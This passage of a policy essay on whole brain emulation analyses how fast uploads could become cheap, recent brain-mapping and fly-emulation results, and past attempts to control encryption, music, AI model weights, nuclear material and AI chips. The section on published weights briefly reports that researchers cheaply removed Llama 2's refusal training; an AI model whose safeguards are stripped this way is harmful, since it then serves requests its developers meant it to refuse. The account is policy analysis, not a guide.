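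If scanning comes last, a few scanned people might become the templates for a very large population. One lineage could then dominate from the start, which would suit anyone hoping to build an upload aggregate from copies of one person. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more uploads would exist at the outset, but they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

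### From a billion dollars to a million

If hardware is the last obstacle to emulation, there will be a delay between the first upload and the first cheap ones. Suppose the first upload needs $1 billion worth of computers, and employers start to want uploads in large numbers when the price reaches $1 million. The price has to fall by a factor of 1,000, which is about ten halvings, or 20 years if it halves every two years. If total spending on computers for uploads is $10 billion, about 10 uploads can run at the start, 320 after ten years and 10,000 after twenty.

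Better software would shorten the window. If programmers soon found a way to run the same upload on a hundredth of the computing power, its price would drop to $10 million at once. The remaining tenfold fall would then take 3.3 halvings, or a little under seven years.

| Software gain soon after the first upload | Window if prices halve every 2 years | Window if prices halve every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
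| None | 20 years | 30 years |
| 10 times | 13 years | 20 years |
| 100 times | under 7 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | none | none |

Even if prices fell smoothly, governments could run out of time abruptly. An upload that costs more than any human's wages has little commercial use, and a partial upload has even less. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson describes emulation as "all-or-nothing" for this reason and expects uploads to displace nearly all human workers over a short period. Futurism's *New Insights On When Humanity Will Reach Singularity* reports that he predicted a transition of about five years. Governments might see two decades in which uploads were too expensive to be widely used, and then a few years in which uploads took most jobs.

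According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, one early upload would fill the memory of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and could run at no more than about five times human speed. Its speed is limited because, for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, all the chips have to finish their calculations and exchange results before any of them can go on. If a regulator takes a week to respond, an upload running at five times human speed has had the equivalent of 35 days unsupervised, compared with nearly two years at 100 times human speed.

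### Hanson's case for a short window

Hanson described a faster fall in cost in "Emulations Go Foom", his main post on uploads in the 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within ten years. The first to succeed would have spent almost anything on fidelity, because it needed an upload that was clearly sane and could hold a conversation. It would then start cutting corners, checking each time that the upload was still sane. Hanson thought the first "several orders of magnitude" of savings would be easy to find, but further savings would quickly become hard.

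An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three of them would use up the entire window in the example. Hanson expected such large savings because the first team would not know which biological details matter and would include far too many. Yudkowsky was sceptical. He accepted that people might copy a bird without understanding it, but thought it a much stronger claim that they could then make the copy hundreds or thousands of times more efficient. He added that anyone who could do that to an upload without driving it insane could also make uploads cleverer.

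The LessWrong essay offers some support for Hanson. A simple program would update every synapse at every time step, which by the essay's estimate would take 400,000 to 1,000,000 H100s. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program could update each synapse only when a signal reaches it. That change reduces the requirement by a factor of 10 to 100, to the 10,000 to 40,000 chips mentioned above, and programmers can make it without any theory of how the mind works.

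Yet programmers already know this technique and would surely use it before the first upload ran. Efficiency gains made before then bring the first upload forward but don't shorten the window after it. The window shortens only if programmers find further gains that require a working human upload to test, such as learning which chemical details a person can do without. They could learn some of that from animals. A late gain of ten or a hundred times therefore seems plausible, and a thousand much less so.

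Training a smaller neural network to imitate the upload might yield a larger gain. The essay cites an estimate that human thought requires about a thousand times less computing than simulating the biology would. Its author could not work out how much of that gap training would close, and doubted that an imitation would stay faithful to the person over months or years.

Hanson thought upheaval would lag behind a rapid fall in cost, because sellers would need months or years to win regulatory approval and find customers. That delay would give governments a little more time. He also doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, so governments would be dealing with several firms at once.

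### When uploads do the research

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson on the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008). He pointed out that once an upload costs less than a human engineer, the project can use uploads to improve its own software, and the size of its research staff depends only on how many computers it can get. He defined three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and uploads have spent on improving the design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of uploaded researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

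ds/dt = h × e

and e itself depends on s, because the purpose of the research is to run more uploads on the same machines.

If efficiency is proportional to knowledge, so that e = ks for some constant k, then ds/dt = hks. Knowledge then grows like compound interest, doubling every ln 2/(hk). More generally, let e = ks^r. Each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1, in which case growth runs away. The table gives the time for each doubling when the first takes 12 months and the hardware stays fixed.

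| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

Shulman regarded steady doubling as a special case that would occur only under very precise conditions. He also noted that the pace of progress depends heavily on h. Ten times as much hardware makes every period in the table ten times shorter, so a project that suddenly gained a country's server farms could turn slow progress into an explosion.

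Researchers now use a similar condition for AI systems that improve AI software. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress speeds up if and only if r is greater than 1, and r is lower if improvements get harder to find or if many researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Forethought's companion piece, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explains that a shortage of new chips might not hold back such growth, because better software gets more out of existing chips. But the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that predictions of runaway growth in AI rest on implausible assumptions about how fast improvement can continue.

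Nobody knows r for uploads, but growth in efficiency would have to stop eventually, because a program that still behaves as a particular person cannot shrink forever. When the feedback starts matters more to a government. Shulman assumed that an upload already costs less than a skilled human. In the billion-dollar example, uploads become that cheap only near the end of the window, since at the beginning the price of one upload would pay several thousand engineers for a year. Hanson's savings could therefore shorten the window, while Shulman's feedback would mostly speed up what comes after it.

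Progress could be very fast after this window. Once an upload needs only $1 million of hardware, a country with $1 trillion of suitable computers could run a million uploads, compared with the few thousand people who built the first one. If a government had only watched prices fall during the window, it could then see a year's worth of the usual progress in emulation happen in a few days.

### Whether governments would seize the project

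Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about what governments would do. Shulman very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a successful project in private hands. He argued that uploads would push wages below what humans can live on and upset the military balance, and that democracies would have to choose between denying uploads the vote and giving them a majority of votes. He thought governments would be less likely to knowingly allow this than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles, and he expected them to use national security laws to take the technology.

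Hanson saw no reason to treat uploads so differently from other inventions that undercut existing producers. He replied that nuclear weapons are useful only in war, whereas firms and countries would adopt uploads to profit from them. He thought Shulman assumed that everyone would act as though a total war were coming, when wars are rare and getting rarer. Shulman answered that he thought peace was possible, and that he wanted treaties with inspections because an unmanaged race would be unstable.

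A firm that feared seizure might try to hide. Shulman imagined it buying an existing company and using it to sell music, games and books that fast uploads had written, or secretly asking a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their server farms. These schemes make sense if uploads are cheap to run, but they would not support an upload that needed a billion dollars' worth of computers. If hardware were the limiting factor when emulation arrived, a government that wanted the first project could therefore probably find it and take it.

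Whether it would want to is harder to judge, because both men argued from what governments should see as their interests and offered little evidence of how governments behave. Hanson's comparison seems weak for the case that worries regulators most, because few cost-cutting inventions also give their owner soldiers and police.

Nationalisation would also be a poor substitute for regulation. Shulman thought that a state with an army of loyal copies would be safe from rebellion and might disarm every other country. Its citizens and neighbours would then have to restrain a government that owned the most powerful upload aggregate in the world. Transparent development under an agreement between states would avoid some of this danger, and a long window would be most useful for this kind of arrangement.

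### Stolen computing power and open methods

The timing argument depends on computing being expensive, but people who steal processor time don't pay for it. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect uploads to destabilise relations between states more.

In the billion-dollar example, a group that could hijack $10 billion worth of machines would not have to wait for prices to fall. It could run ten uploads in the first year, and a few of them might be skilled at breaking into more computers. Shulman's h would no longer be fixed even in the short run. Inspectors also could not find the group by looking for large purchases of chips.

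Physical limits give early uploads some protection against theft. If thousands of chips must exchange results every tenth of a millisecond, a thief needs control of a large data centre, and somebody would probably notice its loss. Messages between home computers scattered around the world take tens of milliseconds, so an upload spread across them would run hundreds of times slower than a human. But when an upload fits on a few machines, the thief can use any that are poorly protected, and their owners may never find out. Weak security would do the most damage late in the window, when governments might think that high prices still gave them a few years.

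Eckersley and Sandberg's recommendation about openness also depends on computer security. They think open methods would make emulation safer if the computers that run uploads can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean towards the first possibility and tentatively favour open science and free software. A plausible reason is that if many groups had the same methods, one group would be less likely to get far ahead, and more people would be looking for faults.

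That recommendation depends on very good computer security, since nobody can take back an open release. Governments can test the security of large data centres years before there are uploads to run in them, so they have little reason to decide on openness in advance.

### What an unused window would be worth

If governments do nothing for the 20 years of the example, they face the same million-dollar uploads, and the same profits from illegal copying, as they would have after a sudden discovery. In some ways they are worse off, because more people know the methods, more scans exist, and the firms that own uploads have had two decades to win allies in parliament. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control gets more expensive as a technology becomes established.

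The years would still be of some use, because doctors would see how an upload's mind goes wrong, courts would decide a few cases, and programmers would have time to secure their machines. These benefits don't depend on legislation, but they do little to stop someone who intends to break the law.

Rules that are easy to enforce only because uploads are expensive would fail as uploads became cheaper. Governments would therefore have to use the time before then to prepare measures that keep working when computing is cheap. They could negotiate inspection rights and train inspectors to keep up with fast uploads. Chip controls might give them more time if they resembled the successful restrictions on earlier technologies.

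Steadily falling prices are an unusually helpful warning, because officials can estimate when an upload will cost $1 million. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg worried that nobody would maintain expensive protections for years against a breakthrough that seemed unlikely. A working mouse emulation and a published price would remove much of that disbelief, but officials could still easily procrastinate when only ten uploads exist and the deadline is fifteen years away.

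A legislature could guard against its own delay by tying rules to the price of an upload instead of a date. It might require a licence for every human upload from the beginning, and start compulsory inspections of large computers when the price fell below $100 million. In the example, that would happen after nearly seven years and leave about 13 before uploads became cheap. A hundredfold gain in software would trigger the inspections immediately and leave a little under seven years. The best time to pass such a law would be after the first mouse upload, when the danger was believable and few firms had anything to lose from it.

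## How far brain research has come and which ingredient may arrive last

Sandberg's 2014 simulation could not show whether computing, scanning or neuroscience would be the last ingredient of emulation to arrive, because its inputs were largely guesses. Researchers have since measured some of those inputs. Their results suggest that neuroscience is furthest behind, though computing could still come last if an upload has to reproduce the chemistry inside cells.

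### Recording, mapping and simulating brains

To emulate an animal, researchers need to record the activity of its neurons, map their connections (the connectome), and run a model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed all three in September 2025, and most figures in this table come from their review.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring map | Best simulations |
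|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 150 | Complete, for about ten worms | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The upper part of the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Whole brain, with fixed connections |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% | The right number of neurons, with invented wiring |

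Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempt covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, but took about one measurement a second, far too few to catch individual signals. Light scatters so much in mouse brains that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no foreseeable technology will record a whole mouse brain this way, let alone a human one. Scientists will therefore have to work out how most human neurons behave from the structure of dead tissue. That may be possible, since one team found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

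Mapping has improved much faster. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish maps cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense is paying people to check the maps. Experts spent about 19 minutes correcting each neuron in a fly's brain, but over 3.5 hours on each one they checked in the human sample. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Neuron-tracing software now makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier methods did, so the checking time should fall a long way.

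The cost of microscopes is harder to reduce. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of today's best electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take more than 100,000 microscopes. A newer method swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under cheaper light microscopes. The LessWrong essay on emulation and AI estimates that an improved version could scan a human brain in a year with 16,000 microscopes, for around $4 billion. Nobody has built that version, but a rich government could probably overcome this obstacle by spending enough money.

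Money is less certain to turn a map into a working brain. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but the best simulated worm can do little more than crawl in zigzags towards a chemical. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Part of the difficulty is that the wiring map omits chemicals that neurons release and that act beyond their synapses. As a result, when researchers stimulated single neurons in worms, the signals often took routes that the map did not predict.

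Learning is the largest gap. A brain stores new memories partly by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses, but most simulations keep their synapses fixed. Researchers struggle to find the rules of these changes because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue and so cannot track a synapse from day to day. The LessWrong essay predicts that a human upload with fixed synapses would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Such an upload could not follow a long meeting, so no lender would pay for a copy of Hanson's lawyer.

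### The fruit fly results of 2026

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company built it from other scientists' models of the fly's brain and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the virtual body touches and tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then updates a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Those commands move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

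The demonstration builds on an earlier finding that a real fly's wiring, with very simple model neurons, is enough to carry the signal from a taste of sugar to the neurons that control feeding. But separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. Engineers trained these controllers to imitate real flies. Staff at Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and what the fly sees has almost no influence on what it does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Eon cautions that the work does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

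Eon's publicity went further, announcing that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Transmitter reported a reply from Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until the worm's network could control the fly. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. Her criticism applies mainly to the walking of Eon's fly, which comes from training, and less to its feeding and grooming signals, which come from the fly's own wiring.

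Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation must at least have accurate wiring, synapses that can form and disappear, neurons modelled in several parts, and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. Of these, Eon's fly has only the wiring. A law that came into force with the first mouse upload would need a test of this kind, because otherwise a convincing video could trigger it years early. One possible test is whether the emulated mouse can learn a maze and remember it the next day.

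The other fly result of 2026 is a better map, published in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). It covers a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) put the total at over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the most neurons in any brain map so far. The nerve cord contains much of the movement circuitry that Eon had to replace with trained controllers. Scientists can also compare this map with existing maps of females to see how much individual flies differ.

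A wiring map shows the brain at one moment and doesn't record what the neurons were doing. Two fish projects go further. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and wiring from the same young zebrafish, the kind of evidence modellers most lack. They also helped map part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, and their collaborators combined the map with other data to explain how that circuit learns. This work covers only one circuit in one fish, but it shows that scientists can work out some of the rules of learning.

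### Stanford's digital brain

The Stanford project announced in November 2026 will model the brain from recordings of its activity, without mapping its wiring. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner will locate their brain activity to within about a millimetre, and wearable magnetic sensors will time it to about a millisecond. The researchers will train an AI model on these recordings and check its predictions against experiments left out of the training. Private donors are funding the project, and The Transmitter reported that Stanford would not disclose the amount.

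The resulting model will be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not an emulation. Scientists have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, which contains about 16,000 identified cells and 150 million synapses. An MRI scanner blends the activity of a similar volume into a single reading. Many different wirings would give the same readings, so the training cannot recover any particular volunteer's wiring.

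The Stanford team hopes that combining the two kinds of recording will let the model predict brain activity as finely as electrodes inside the brain could measure it. Even if that works, about 140 hours of recording per person would miss nearly everything the person remembers. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will even help explain how brains work.

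The project is therefore weak evidence of when emulation will arrive, but it points to a gap that lawmakers might leave. If a company trained a model on one person's brain recordings, emails and conversations, the model might imitate that person well enough to do some of their work, and rules about scanning and copying brains would not cover it.

### How many uploads today's computers could run

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that running one human upload would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. Chips have improved greatly since then, but nobody has narrowed that range much because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, says researchers have not agreed on what would be "good enough".

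In 2024 the AI company xAI assembled a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and planned to double it. Suppose one of the largest data centres of 2026 has the equivalent of a million H100s, as a round figure. It could perform about 6.7 × 10^19 operations per second of the kind that brain models need, and its fast memory would hold about 80 million gigabytes. The table shows how many uploads it could run at human speed.

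| What the model tracks | Operations per second for one upload | Uploads on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as single units | 10^15 | About 130 |
| Simple spiking neurons | 10^18 | About 67 |
| Neurons in five electrical parts, with efficient software | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 25 to 100 |
| Full electrical detail | 10^22 | None (150 times too slow) |
| Chemistry inside cells | 10^25 | None (150,000 times too slow) |
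| Individual molecular complexes | 10^30 | None (15 billion times too slow) |

The five-part row uses the LessWrong essay's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per upload, and the other rows use Sandberg and Bostrom's figures. Memory sets the limit in the first and third rows. The processors could handle 67,000 uploads at the coarsest level, but even the lowest storage estimate, 5 × 10^15 bits, would fill nearly 8,000 chips for each upload. Zanichelli and colleagues find the same problem in brain simulation generally, because processors have improved much faster than memory or the links between chips. These links could reduce the number of uploads further. A Japanese team's simulation of 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, on a supercomputer with 82,944 processors, ran 578 times slower than real time.

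At the three coarser levels, the computers for a first upload already exist, and the missing ingredient is scanning or neuroscience. The hardware overhang is not yet large. If an H100 costs about $30,000, the 20,000 chips for a typical five-part upload would cost $600 million. A breakthrough today would leave governments close to the start of the billion-dollar window, with a few extremely expensive uploads and many years before they became cheap. But chip prices will keep falling until the breakthrough comes. If computing costs halve every two years, the window shrinks as follows.

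| First working upload | Cost of its computers | Time until the cost reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $600 million | About 18 years |
| 2036 | About $19 million | About 8 years |
| 2046 | About $600,000 | None |

Nobody expects an upload in 2026, so part of the time governments have to prepare will pass before any upload exists. If they wait for the first human upload before preparing, uploads may already be cheap enough to employ by then.

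If uploads need the chemistry inside cells, the price of computing would have to halve about 17 times before the money that buys a million H100s today could run even one upload. At the same rate of one halving every two years, that would take about 34 years. Hardware would then probably be the last ingredient to arrive, and there would be a long warning. The levels of detail that most of Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought likely could lead to either outcome.

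Governments could learn which outcome to expect well before anyone emulates a human. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting every available kind of data on worms, flies and young zebrafish, then removing details from the models to see which details matter. If a fly emulation with simple neurons could learn and remember as real flies do, officials would have good reason to expect a short window. If it failed until researchers added the chemistry, officials could plan for a longer window, though a human brain might still need details that a fly's does not.

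### Whether AI arrives first

AI could make the last steps happen quickly. It already does most of the tracing in brain maps, and more capable systems could design experiments and look for the missing rules of learning. Some of the work would still take time, because technicians have to preserve, cut, stain and image real tissue, and would want to test the method on mice first. The LessWrong essay estimates that even with AI far better than human scientists, a first human upload would take at least six months and more likely over a year. It also cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 uploads if the chips were used for nothing else. A government used to decades of slow brain research could have about a year to react, and the computers needed to run uploads would already exist.

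The same essay argues that uploads would hardly matter by then. Its author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while emulation would take longer at current funding levels. Since each early upload would need tens of thousands of chips, a firm that wanted cheap, capable workers would do better to run AI on them. Better software might make uploads far cheaper, but AI would be getting cheaper too.

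This is a strong argument against expecting a mass workforce of uploads, and it weakens Hanson's case that a cap on copies could not be enforced. If AI could do the work of John Smith's $1-a-year copies for 50 cents, his hidden copies would lose money, and he would have no reason to break the law.

But people may want uploads for reasons that AI cannot satisfy. Zanichelli and colleagues mention scientists who want to understand memory and decision-making, doctors who want to test treatments, and people who hope that machines built like human brains will share human values. Catherine Liang, another doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says uploading could in theory free people from ageing and disease, but warns that the original person might die while a copy lives on. A dying person who wants to go on living will not accept a chatbot instead. A ruler who distrusts AI might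 prefer copies of a loyal general.

If these motives replaced cheap labour as the reason for illegal uploading, a regulator would probably face far fewer illegal uploads, because most people who want to survive need only one copy of themselves. But fines would do little to deter a dying billionaire or a dictator.

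## What happened when governments restricted technologies already in use

Past restrictions on technology give some evidence of how hard governments would try to enforce limits on uploads and how many people would break them, though neither can be calculated in advance. To run an illegal upload, a person would need a file, a large computer and, at some point, a specialist willing to scan a human brain. Governments have tried to control similar things before: information that anyone can copy, equipment and materials that few suppliers make, and medical procedures that most professionals refuse to perform.

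### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In most cases they could freely sell encryption products abroad only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley took three and a half hours to find one by testing possible keys on about 250 workstations.

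Customs officers could inspect boxes of software but not downloads. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and users soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages into a computer.

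*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that foreign firms were selling 805 encryption products from 35 countries by May 1999, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. A group that campaigned for looser rules paid for part of the survey, but the survey lists the products and their makers, so anyone could check the count. One German firm, Brokat, had taken half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than American browsers could.

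The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US government retreated in steps from its limits on encryption exports. In late 1996 the President moved civilian encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's export rules. In 1998 officials relaxed the limits on 56-bit keys, and in September 1999 they announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

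The controls did have some effect while they lasted. Hoffman and colleagues summarise a 1996 government study which found that the rules may have discouraged American companies from putting better security into ordinary software. Those companies dominated the world market, so for several years most people used weak encryption, although anyone who cared enough could get the strong kind. Legal limits on copying and speed in commercial emulation software might work similarly. Most firms would probably use the standard product with its limits, but the few people a regulator most wanted to stop would use something else.

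### Music

Copyright law already forbade people to share music when the file-sharing service Napster opened in June 1999, and a 1998 US law had made it illegal to break copy protection. Napster still had tens of millions of users within two years. Because it kept a central index of who was offering which songs, record companies could sue it and a court could shut it down. A court did so in July 2001, and users moved to services with no central index.

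Record companies then pursued about 35,000 Americans between 2003 and 2008. Judging by surveys, some 35 million were downloading music, so each had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being pursued over those five years. A typical settlement was around $4,000, which made the expected penalty about $4, less than the price of one album. The deterrence condition (p × F > G) therefore failed for anyone who wanted more than a few songs.

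Copy protection for music failed because a player has to unlock a song to play it. A skilled person can therefore extract an unlocked copy, which everyone else can use without any skill. Apple had removed the protection from its music store by the spring of 2009. American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014.

The music industry recovered when subscription services began to offer nearly all recorded music for about $10 a month, which left people little to gain from copying illegally. Cheap AI could similarly reduce what owners gain from running hidden uploads, at least for owners who only want the work done.

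### AI models with published weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta released the weights of later versions publicly, and by March 2025 it had counted a billion downloads.

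Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at army institutions, had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta had also trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 researchers undid most of that training for less than $200. A person who had the model file could get around both the licence and the built-in limits.

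Governments have hardly tried to restrict published AI model weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished weights, but it exempted published ones, and the next administration dropped it in May. This case is therefore better evidence about limits built into a file than about what a determined government could achieve.

The LLaMA leak is also the closest of the three cases to emulation, because a model is a file that does skilled work on the same kind of chips an upload would use. But at the lowest storage estimate, 5 × 10^15 bits, an upload's saved state would be about 3,000 times the size of the leaked files. A thief would need 58 days to copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a network administrator might well notice. An employee with physical access could instead copy the data onto about 30 large hard disks and take them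 off site.

### Nuclear material

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2025 nine did. Under a 1968 treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check its plutonium, its uranium and the plants that process them. Nuclear reactors had already spread to dozens of countries by then, so these checks, called safeguards, are an example of controlling a technology already in use.

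Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh and measure nuclear material, put seals and cameras on stores, and wipe surfaces for dust that would reveal undeclared work. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much ready-to-use material within a month. An upload running at 100 times human speed would experience more than eight years in that time.

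Nuclear safeguards have failed both to detect violations and to stop violations that inspectors had detected. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with an agreement that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it. In North Korea, inspectors had known since 1992 that the government's declarations were inconsistent, but enforcement failed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006.

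Libya's nuclear programme is the case most relevant to leaked scan files. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya drawings for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, thousands of parts and a warhead design. Libya still had no working enrichment plant in 2003, when Western governments intercepted a shipload of parts and Libya gave up the programme. Although the designs had leaked completely, the machines and the skills to run them remained scarce.

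Safeguards probably explain only part of why so few states have nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built them, but had less reason to because the United States had promised to defend them.

### AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Few products have so few suppliers, so the chip rules are a fair test of what a hardware control can do.

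Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had nevertheless brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI guessed that authorities and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second method, which multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, gave a median of about 700,000.

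CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier put the figure for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000, which is still a lot, to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year, but the two estimates are only partly independent because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

The rules also made the chips more expensive. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the price of computing halves every two years, a buyer who pays double today gets as much computing for the money as a legal buyer could have got two years ago. For someone with enough money and a willing dealer, the controls therefore amounted to a delay of up to two years. A delay of that length would be useful in the early stages of emulation, but it is far shorter than the 18-year window that 2026 chip prices would allow.

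#### What inspectors saw

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged people connected with the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia servers to China. Epoch AI values the servers in the case at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors added a third defendant on 8 December, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the charges.

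For a regulator of uploads, the alleged method matters more than the sums. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the smugglers allegedly set up replica servers to pass American inspections after shipping the real ones. If the allegation is true, inspectors visited the right building and counted the right number of machines without detecting that the real ones were gone. A manufacturer may also be unable to account for all its chips. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that one Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found equipment equal to about 86,000. The difference could be due to smuggling or something innocent.

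Penalties have been large, though mostly for offences other than chip smuggling. The Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties in a year for illegal transfers of chip technology to China, Fortune (2026) reported in May, but the biggest cases involved manufacturing equipment and design software. Applied Materials, for example, agreed to a penalty of $252 million over $126 million worth of equipment, twice the value of the goods. If officials catch one offender in four, a fine of twice the shipment's value costs offenders half its value on average. A manufacturer with a 30% profit margin would therefore lose money by breaking the rules. A smuggler who resells chips at double the price would still make a profit, though the prospect of prison might deter him.

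#### Location checks

A regulator could instead locate chips, for example by having a trusted server send each chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could make it seem nearer only by extracting its secret key and putting the key in a machine closer to the server.

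Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University researchers that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and the checks do not show who is using the chip. Nvidia's own tool relies on signed reports that only the company's two newest chip families support.

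On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use this tool, but it gave no start date. The tool covered over 100,000 chips at the time, compared with an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents that had already been diverted.

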